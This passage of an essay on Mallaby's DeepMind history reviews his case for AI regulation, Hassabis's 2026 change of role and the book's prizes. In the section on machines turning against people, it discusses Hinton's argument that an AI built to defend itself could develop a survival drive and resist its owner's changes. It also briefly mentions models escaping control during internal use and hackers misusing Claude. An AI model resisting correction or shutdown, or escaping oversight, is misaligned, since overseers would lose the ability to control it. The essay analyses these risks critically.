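The LessWrong reviewer calls the book "a very good history of DeepMind" and says most of it seems carefully researched. The reviewer's complaints are small, and only one concerns a plain error. Mallaby refers to "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute is a separate American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

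The list also includes the sentence about abstract thought that annoyed Knowles. The LessWrong reviewer calls it "misleading at best", because there is evidence of abstract thinking from more than 70,000 years ago and the ability probably developed gradually. Scholars still argue about the dates and about what counts as abstract, so it is a weakness that Mallaby presented one side as settled. He did so because he needed a dramatic starting point.

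Mallaby's comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to children of four and nine is a matter of opinion. The reviewer thinks AI advances by about two years of human age per calendar year and was only reaching the level of a nine-year-old in 2026. At that rate, GPT-2 would have been minus five in 2019, so the reviewer's scale works no better than Mallaby's. No child's age describes a model that may write a good essay and then fail to plan a simple task.

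The last complaint concerns Hinton, who told Mallaby that there are no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. The reviewer thinks Mallaby should have challenged this, and gives counterexamples including a parasite that alters the behaviour of mice, a fungus that takes over ants, and cats that train their owners to feed them. Mallaby quoted Hinton accurately, so the exaggeration is Hinton's, though Mallaby let it pass. The counterexamples show that Hinton's claim is too absolute, but they are less reassuring about AI, because parasites evolved their control over a very long time, against hosts that were not learning how they worked.

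## Mallaby's argument about the AI race and regulation

Mallaby's history of DeepMind is also an argument about who should control AI. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a June review, he concludes after some 450 pages that competition has swept aside the people, systems and personal commitments that stood for safety. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who built AI knew from the start that it might be catastrophic.
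2. They tried repeatedly to govern it themselves, and failed.
3. Competition then removed their reasons for caution, because a company that stops alone loses its position without stopping anyone else.
4. Governments must therefore act, and the American and Chinese governments must act together.

The premises of Mallaby's argument come from the history in the book. He has developed the conclusion mostly in articles and interviews since then, as the law professor Jack Goldsmith pointed out to him in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*.

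### Do the premises hold?

Mallaby's best evidence that the builders understood the danger is that several laboratories began as safer alternatives to an earlier one. Musk and Altman said OpenAI would be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Mallaby described this to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, as "a competitive safety thing". Each laboratory founded to make AI safer also added a competitor to the race.

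Goldsmith doubts that all these people meant what they said, since a company that has asked for regulation has an excuse if something goes wrong. Mallaby agrees about Altman, who he thinks is probably insincere now but may have meant it in 2015. He thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most likely to choose safety under pressure and Altman the most likely to choose speed, with Hassabis somewhere in between. The premise requires only that these people knew of the danger, and their warnings show that they did, whether or not Mallaby is right about their sincerity.

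His evidence that self-government fails is narrower. DeepMind's attempts all took place at one company, and they failed largely because its owner would not let outsiders overrule it. OpenAI's board failed differently, when the staff sided with Altman. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because in April 2026 it showed real restraint by limiting Mythos to selected organisations, though it could reverse that decision whenever it liked.

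Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that if one or two laboratories are safe and the other eight are not, "you haven't improved global safety". This is too strong. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If two of them become perfectly safe, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent. Mallaby's claim is closer to the truth if the two careful laboratories were unlikely to cause a disaster anyway, or if their customers move to careless rivals.

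His main example of a powerless lab leader is Amodei, who told the Pentagon not to use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Mallaby says it otherwise does only to companies like China's Huawei. This supports his view that one company can't hold out alone. But it also complicates his conclusion, because the government punished a company for being careful. Goldsmith raised a related worry, that a state with powerful AI could watch and control its citizens far more closely. Mallaby agreed but said little about how to prevent it.

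### Misuse, and machines that turn against people

Mallaby describes two main dangers. One is that criminals, terrorists or hostile governments will use AI to do harm. He has taken part in an exercise in which a cyberattack by an unknown enemy shut down a country's infrastructure, leaving people hungry and in the dark. He also cites a real attack in Mexico, where hackers used Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, to steal electoral records. Anthropic and OpenAI cut the hackers off when they found out, which Mallaby sees as proof that AI needs a "kill switch". However, their control over the models did not prevent the attack from starting.

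The other danger is that AI systems themselves will turn against people. For the first couple of years of his research, Mallaby didn't worry much about this. He expected machines to become cleverer than people, but thought they would have no motive to dominate anyone because they lacked the survival drive that evolution gave humans.

Hinton changed Mallaby's mind during two hours together in a Toronto kitchen. He asked Mallaby to imagine a country that owns a powerful AI and fears an enemy will attack it. Cyberattacks happen too fast for people to respond, Hinton argued, so the country would let the AI defend itself. The AI would then have something like a survival instinct, even though it never evolved one. Mallaby told Mounk that this removed the distinction on which he had based his "confidence".

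Hinton gives a good reason to think that people could build a drive to survive into a machine. But a system that fights off intruders won't necessarily resist its owner, just as a burglar alarm doesn't stop the householder from turning it off. Hinton's argument also requires the AI to treat its owner's attempts to change it as attacks. Training might produce that behaviour by accident, but the cyberattack example doesn't show that it would.

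Mallaby now says he can see the case for being very worried, but "temperamentally and emotionally, I just can't get there". He finds Yudkowsky's near certainty of doom ridiculous, and thinks people's estimates mostly reflect how gloomy they are. One of Hinton's former students told Mallaby that Hinton used to expect biological weapons to wipe out humanity. The influence of temperament is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but it affects cheerful people equally, including Mallaby.

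### Hassabis's verdict on himself

Near the end of the book, Hassabis tells Mallaby that his situation is paradoxical. Around 2010, he and Legg predicted very powerful AI by about 2030, and they have since done much to bring it about. Mallaby paraphrased Hassabis to Goldsmith in the first person: "I've delivered on this vision in an amazingly gratifying way." But Hassabis had also hoped to control the technology and make it safe, "and that hasn't worked".

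Hassabis's remaining answer is his personal influence inside Google. Mallaby calls this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world". He has considered calling Hassabis a hypocrite, but asks what good Hassabis would do by leaving to become a professor, since the race would go on without him.

That is a reasonable defence for one person, but everybody else in the race can make it too, so it would never slow anyone down. It also doesn't excuse everything Hassabis did. Under him, Google DeepMind released open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. Mallaby says Hassabis considers such models dangerous because nobody can control them after release. Google could have stopped publishing them without leaving the race.

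Hassabis prefers to work on safety in private. In 2023 he suggested that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hold an international conference on AI safety and invite China. Mallaby learned this from Sunak's advisers, not from Hassabis. When Mallaby learned of Project Mario through leaks, Hassabis's general counsel tried to tell him he wasn't allowed to publish it. Private persuasion may sometimes work better than a public fight, but outsiders can't tell how hard Hassabis has tried.

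### From CERN to a Wall Street regulator

Hassabis has long wanted an international body for AI like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded by many countries. Mallaby told Mounk that this body would set AI policies, which either it or national governments would enforce. That sounds more like a regulator than like CERN, which runs experiments and has no power over other laboratories. A shared laboratory could replace some of the competitors, while a regulator would leave them all competing under common rules.

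Governments have not built either one. Sunak held his conference at Bletchley Park in late 2023, and China attended. Britain, the United States and several other countries set up national AI safety institutes, and a DeepMind scientist became chief scientist of the British institute. Mallaby calls the conference a start that produced no concrete result.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a less international plan, an American-led standards body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) adds that AI companies would pay for the body, technical experts would staff it and the American government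 would supervise it. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that he discussed the plan with the leaders of other laboratories.

This plan has a better chance than an AI version of CERN, because it needs only one government to agree. But it gives other countries much less say, and a regulator that depends on the industry for money and expertise may become too friendly with it.

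### What Mallaby wants governments to do

Mallaby told Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, in September 2026 that governments should regulate AI as soon as possible, that Europe will have to follow America's lead, and that there is a way to talk to China about safety (*We are at a moment of peril with AI*, 2026). He had explained his reasons in several interviews that spring and summer.

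His simplest proposal is compulsory testing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, recorded in June, he compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which American agencies check for safety. He calls his plan "perfectly simple". A federal authority would try to get each new frontier model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and would block the release of any model that did.

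Testing a general AI model before release would be difficult because people can use it for almost anything and may discover a dangerous use after its release, whereas a medicine treats particular illnesses. Such tests would also do more to prevent misuse than to stop machines turning against people, because a model could escape human control while its developer is still using it internally.

Mallaby also wants much more research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He suggests that companies spend perhaps 20 per cent as much on safety research as on training, or $200 million for a $1 billion training run. He argues that a company will pay for some safety because it gains when customers trust its product. But it will spend less than society needs, because it would bear only a small part of the cost if its model helped someone shut down a power grid.

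Mallaby's most controversial proposal is to ban open-weight versions of the most powerful models while allowing small academic ones. He thinks governments have avoided this because companies such as Meta make open-weight models and because China does too. Mounk points out that these models are cheap and let people work with private documents without sending them to anyone else. A ban would therefore harm many legitimate users. It would not stop thieves either, and Mallaby acknowledges that somebody has already hacked Mythos.

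### Europe and China

Mallaby thinks Europe should stop trying to make every part of its own AI, since even the United States can't do that. Instead, it should use its strengths in the supply chain as leverage, such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. But he says America could force ASML to obey, as it did over chip exports to China. So Europe's leverage may be useful against other countries but of little use against Washington.

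In the spring he suggested that Britain and other middle-sized powers should start talking to China without waiting for the United States. He did not expect them to reach an agreement until America had a new president. His September view that Europe must follow America is compatible with this only if the Europeans limit themselves to preparing an agenda.

Mallaby proposes that the United States let China buy more advanced chips if China stops releasing powerful open-weight models. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reports that he argued in *The New York Times* that America's export controls on chips had failed. He observes that China's best models are only months behind America's, and that the gap has narrowed since the controls began in 2022.

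Goldsmith replied that the controls were supposed to slow China down, not stop it. If America gets a model like Mythos six months before China does, it can use that time to repair its computer systems. Mallaby conceded that this was a "finely balanced argument". The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they achieved nothing.

Mallaby is willing to give up part of America's lead because he does not believe the first country to build superintelligence will win everything. He rejects the scenario in which an AI writes a better version of itself, which writes a better one still, until nobody can catch up. He argues that even a brilliant model needs data centres and electricity, and that each law firm or army would still have to work out how to use it. His bargain depends most on this assumption. If AI can improve itself very quickly, selling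 China more chips could be a terrible mistake.

Mallaby models the bargain on nuclear diplomacy. Countries agreed to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections and promised not to build bombs. Under his version, smaller countries could adapt powerful AI models to their own languages and cultures. In return, they would release no open-weight versions and let inspectors monitor their large groups of AI chips. In June he added that a country with a responsible safety institute could have its own kill switch.

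Goldsmith doubts this would work. Inspectors would have to monitor chips, data centres, models and knowledge, much of it inside private companies, and the same model can do both harmless and harmful things. He also thinks a treaty would take far too long. Mallaby calls this view "massively defeatist" and says that America and China together could control the supply of chips, which everyone else needs.

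Controlling chips would help most with regulating training, because the largest models need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so inspectors could easily miss a criminal group using one. The treaty would therefore have to come before somebody releases a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. This explains Mallaby's sense of urgency and strengthens Goldsmith's point about time.

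### Was the race inevitable?

Mallaby says it was "predictable" that several laboratories would compete instead of leaving the work to the single team that Hassabis wanted. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and objects to a line in the book saying that the rivalry between America and China made it "almost impossible to stanch the intra-US race dynamic". The reviewer can't tell whether this is Mallaby's opinion or Hassabis's, but replies that Musk and Altman started a race with Google for reasons unrelated to China, and that more hostile countries have agreed on nuclear treaties.

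The dates support the reviewer's account of how the race began. OpenAI was already competing with Google in 2015, but Mallaby dates the "China shock" to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very strong model. American officials had worried about China earlier, and restricted chip exports shortly before ChatGPT came out. But the line in the book is about stopping the race, and Chinese competition can make American companies unwilling to slow down now even if it had little to do with why they began.

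A stronger argument than China for the race's inevitability is that Google published the transformer for anyone to use, several companies could afford the computers, and whoever built AGI might become enormously rich and powerful. Without Musk and Altman, somebody else would probably have challenged DeepMind.

The best reply is that, although several rival laboratories were hard to avoid, the speed of the race depended on decisions that could have gone differently. Hassabis turned down OpenAI's offer of cooperation, and a false rumour hurried the release of ChatGPT. If the leading companies had reached an agreement, they would still have competed, but they would probably have had more time for testing.

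The nuclear precedent gives weaker support to the reviewer's argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads. The treaty is good evidence that enemies can limit an arms race, but not that they can avoid one. Mallaby's proposal requires only that they can limit one, and he uses the same precedent to support it.

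Two developments in 2026 suggest that governments and companies can still slow the race. The Trump administration had favoured speed over regulation, but changed course when it saw what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. Mallaby says officials limited who could have the model, then let Anthropic release it more widely, and then objected to foreigners using it. Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. The government could clearly stop a leading company within days. But Mallaby complains that it did not restrict OpenAI's powerful hacking model, and a rule for one company mostly helps its rivals.

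In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then moves on to regulation, coordination among democracies and finally agreements with China, according to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026). The companies' willingness to make such promises together is evidence against the idea that competition has removed every reason for caution. But voluntary promises can fail in the same way as DeepMind's earlier arrangements, and Amodei's call for government intervention supports Mallaby's conclusion.

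Carr objects that this plan treats China as the difficult last participant, although China already has an extensive system of AI rules and assessments. Mallaby makes a similar point based on eight days in China in March, when researchers and company leaders talked to him about AI acting against its users, though he admits that such a short visit doesn't make him an expert. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it used as an excuse to protect American laboratories or increase rivalry with China.

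Cooperation between the two governments still looks difficult. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, Bremmer (2026) sees them heading towards confrontation. Mallaby expects regulation eventually, but fears it may take a disaster like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also consider how a crisis could lead countries to work together. It might create the political will, but it could also make each government blame the other, especially if nobody knew who was responsible.

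Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek international safeguards against losing control of AI. This resembles Mallaby's idea of middle-sized powers starting the conversation, and it has the same limitation, because Britain would still need America and China to agree.

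## Hassabis's change of role and the book's prizes, August to December 2026

On 5 August 2026, four months after the book came out, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, the drug company. Google published both messages that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

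Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over. He had studied under LeCun, joined DeepMind in its early days and co-written the 2013 paper on Atari games. He now oversees the development of Gemini, research on the most advanced models and the Gemini app teams. But his title is senior vice-president, not chief executive, and he reports to Pichai.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left after 27 years. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Dean was starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Gemini lost both of its remaining co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, in a day. The third, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI in June, less than two years after his expensive return to Google. Alphabet's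 shares fell by 4 or 5 per cent on the news.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Google is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Dean told *The New York Times* that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Hassabis had spent years asking Google for that kind of freedom. Google had less to lose by granting it to Dean, because he left without Gemini, whereas an independent DeepMind would have taken its technology with it.

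### Why Hassabis gave up the job

In his message, Hassabis said that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". He would also do more at Isomorphic, because he considers human health the most important use of AI. In a public post quoted in AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he spoke of "accelerating scientific breakthroughs". Pichai said he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. Pichai also insisted on X that Hassabis was "stepping up", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

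Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, largely supports this account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. When Albergotti interviewed him in June, he seemed uninterested in talking about Google's consumer products. His enthusiasm for science was already evident in 2025, when three people familiar with the effort told reporters that he had made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives.

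Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) provides firmer evidence of a gradual handover. In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the new title of chief AI architect, made him a direct report, and moved him from London to California. Kavukcuoglu stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis, so he reported to both men for the next fourteen months.

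Other reports connect the change with Google's difficulties. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three current DeepMind employees and a former one. Google had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but was still testing it in August. The strongest model it had released, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

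One engineer traced the trouble to the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. Being behind was also exhausting. The engineer had long been working sixty-hour weeks, and said people burn out when every week is an emergency.

Some of the criticism targeted Hassabis himself. The same engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini work area, and the former employee called him "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. It admitted that it needed to improve at coding but did not give the delays as a reason for the change. It told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

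Neither set of anonymous sources is neutral. People familiar with Hassabis's thinking would probably want his departure to look like his own choice, and tired engineers who are behind schedule may blame a leader for problems he did not cause. Both accounts could also be true, as Hassabis may have been glad to stop managing Gemini when Google wanted someone else to do it.

### What happened to the title

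Hassabis's love of science explains why he left the post, but not why Google didn't fill it. If Google had only wanted a different person in charge, it could have made Kavukcuoglu chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also describes leadership shifting away from London.

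Google disputes this. Its spokesperson said that much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The Information argues that the change "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

The point about the daily work on Gemini is a good one, but a chief executive can also refuse to release a model, or make his superiors overrule him openly. As chair, Hassabis will advise Kavukcuoglu and the heads of the teams, but neither man's message mentions any power to stop them. Mallaby concludes that Hassabis had come to rely on personal influence instead of formal safeguards, so the loss of a chief executive's authority matters more to the book's argument than to Google's release schedule.

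A dispute that spring had already raised doubts about how much Hassabis's influence could achieve. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Hassabis had said the terms of DeepMind's sale ruled out military uses of its technology. In 2018 Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

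More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months, tried to enlist Dean, and resigned in June. A group of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning in May for a recognised union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

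Google made the Pentagon deal while Hassabis was still chief executive. He may have supported it, so the deal does not prove that he lost an argument. But the employees addressed their letter to Pichai, presumably because they thought the decision was his.

The new job could still give Hassabis more influence over public policy. He now has more time to persuade governments and other laboratories to accept the American standards body he proposed in July, and he may be more convincing when he is no longer responsible for releasing the next Gemini on time. In the meantime, however, he would have less say over what his own laboratory does.

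### The comeback after the book

Mallaby ends the story with Hassabis leading Google's recovery. The events of August 2026 make it harder to say how much credit Hassabis deserves for what Gemini had achieved by November 2025. Albergotti's sources say Hassabis had been withdrawing for at least a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of a public leaderboard in March 2025, before Kavukcuoglu's promotion, and Gemini 3 Pro did so five months after the promotion. Axios reports that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. Hassabis himself wrote in his message that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while".

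The dates also complicate the idea of a comeback followed by a decline. If the engineer who spoke to Nolan is right, Google's later crisis stemmed from its neglect of coding in the summer of 2025, a few months before Gemini 3 Pro's success made the company appear to have recovered from its previous crisis.

Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, suggested as an explanation that Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis believed other research, such as world models, mattered more to his long-term goal. A world model is a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Readers of the book will recognise a similar belief behind Gaia, DeepMind's failed simulation of nature. Even if Hassabis is right about the long term, he could be a poor choice to run a company's most urgent product.

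Another of Mallaby's judgements has held up better. In March, according to TBPN Digest, he contrasted DeepMind's secure place inside Alphabet with OpenAI, which did not expect to break even until 2030 and whose users mostly did not pay. In August Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, similarly told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having the best models, while Google could do very well without the best models because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications.

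Quarterly revenue at Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, had just risen by 24 per cent to $120 billion. But spending on AI and other investment had pushed the company's free cash flow, the money left after such spending, below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004.

Mallaby discussed Hassabis with the writer Robert Wright on 19 August, two weeks after the announcement. In *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for AGI*, Wright (2026) lists the subjects of their conversation, including whether DeepMind lost its lead in language models because of world models and whether Hassabis has a messiah complex, but not the change of job. The question about world models is close to Shipper's criticism, and it suggests that the two men were interested in the choices behind Google's difficulties as well as in Hassabis's character.

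### Gemini 4 and self-improving AI

Gemini kept gaining users while specialists complained about it. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by the time of the reorganisation. In October Alphabet announced that the app had passed 1 billion, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, so these numbers reflect its reach more than the quality of its models.

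Gemini 4 has since come out. Hassabis had mentioned "great progress" on it in his farewell message, so he and Kavukcuoglu share the credit. One version, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the previous trend on Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability. The laboratory attributed this to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

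In the same October statement, Google DeepMind said that AI was not significantly speeding up its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Writing code is also only part of the work. If programming takes up 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole project still takes 80 per cent as long, because the other 60 per cent is unchanged.

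Kavukcuoglu sounded more impressed a few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements can both be true if AI is doing a lot of the work but each new advance is harder to make. The laboratory's view may also have changed during the autumn, or its leader may have been more willing to boast than its researchers were.

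This matters for Mallaby's proposals on regulation, because he doubts that self-improving AI will let one country leave all its competitors behind. The October figures support his view better than the November interview does. Neither is conclusive, because a laboratory can depend heavily on AI for years before the pace of its research changes much.

### Bestseller lists and the *Financial Times* award

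None of this seems to have damaged the book. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year* confirms that it was a *New York Times* best seller, but doesn't give its position on the list or the number of copies sold.

*The Economist* chose *The Infinity Machine* as one of the best books of 2026, according to Year-End Lists' *Economist* (2026), an index of the magazine's selections. The choice is less independent than most, because Mallaby used to work at the magazine. The list also includes Liaquat Ahamed's history of the first great depression, *1873*, which competed with Mallaby's book for the year's best-known prize in business writing.

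That prize is the Business Book of the Year Award, which the *Financial Times* now runs with the bank Standard Chartered. It goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Ten judges picked six finalists, which Roush (2026) lists in *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year*:

- *1873*, by Liaquat Ahamed
- *Off the Scales*, by Aimee Donnellan, about the weight-loss drug Ozempic
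- *The Infinity Machine*, by Sebastian Mallaby
- *Project Maven*, by Katrina Manson, about AI in warfare
- *Blood Will Flow*, by Alex Perry, about the oil and gas business
- *Prophecy*, by Carissa Véliz, about prediction from ancient oracles to AI

Half of the shortlist was therefore about AI. Google made its 2018 promise about weapons after its staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the subject of Manson's book.

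Mallaby won the FT Business Book of the Year award on 2 December, at a ceremony at Tate Modern in London. He received £30,000, and each of the other five finalists received £10,000, according to Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*. He is the first author to win twice; he first won in 2016, for his biography of Greenspan.

Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times* and chair of the judges, called the book "wonderfully written and reported" and praised Mallaby for "capturing and illuminating a critical era in global business". In her published reasons, she did not mention his case for regulating AI. The judges announced their shortlist two months after Hassabis gave up his post, so they evidently did not think the book had to end with him succeeding.

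The two previous winners were also about AI. Stephen Witt won in 2025 for *The Thinking Machine*, about Jensen Huang and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Parmy Olson won in 2024 for *Supremacy*, about the rivalry between Hassabis and Altman.
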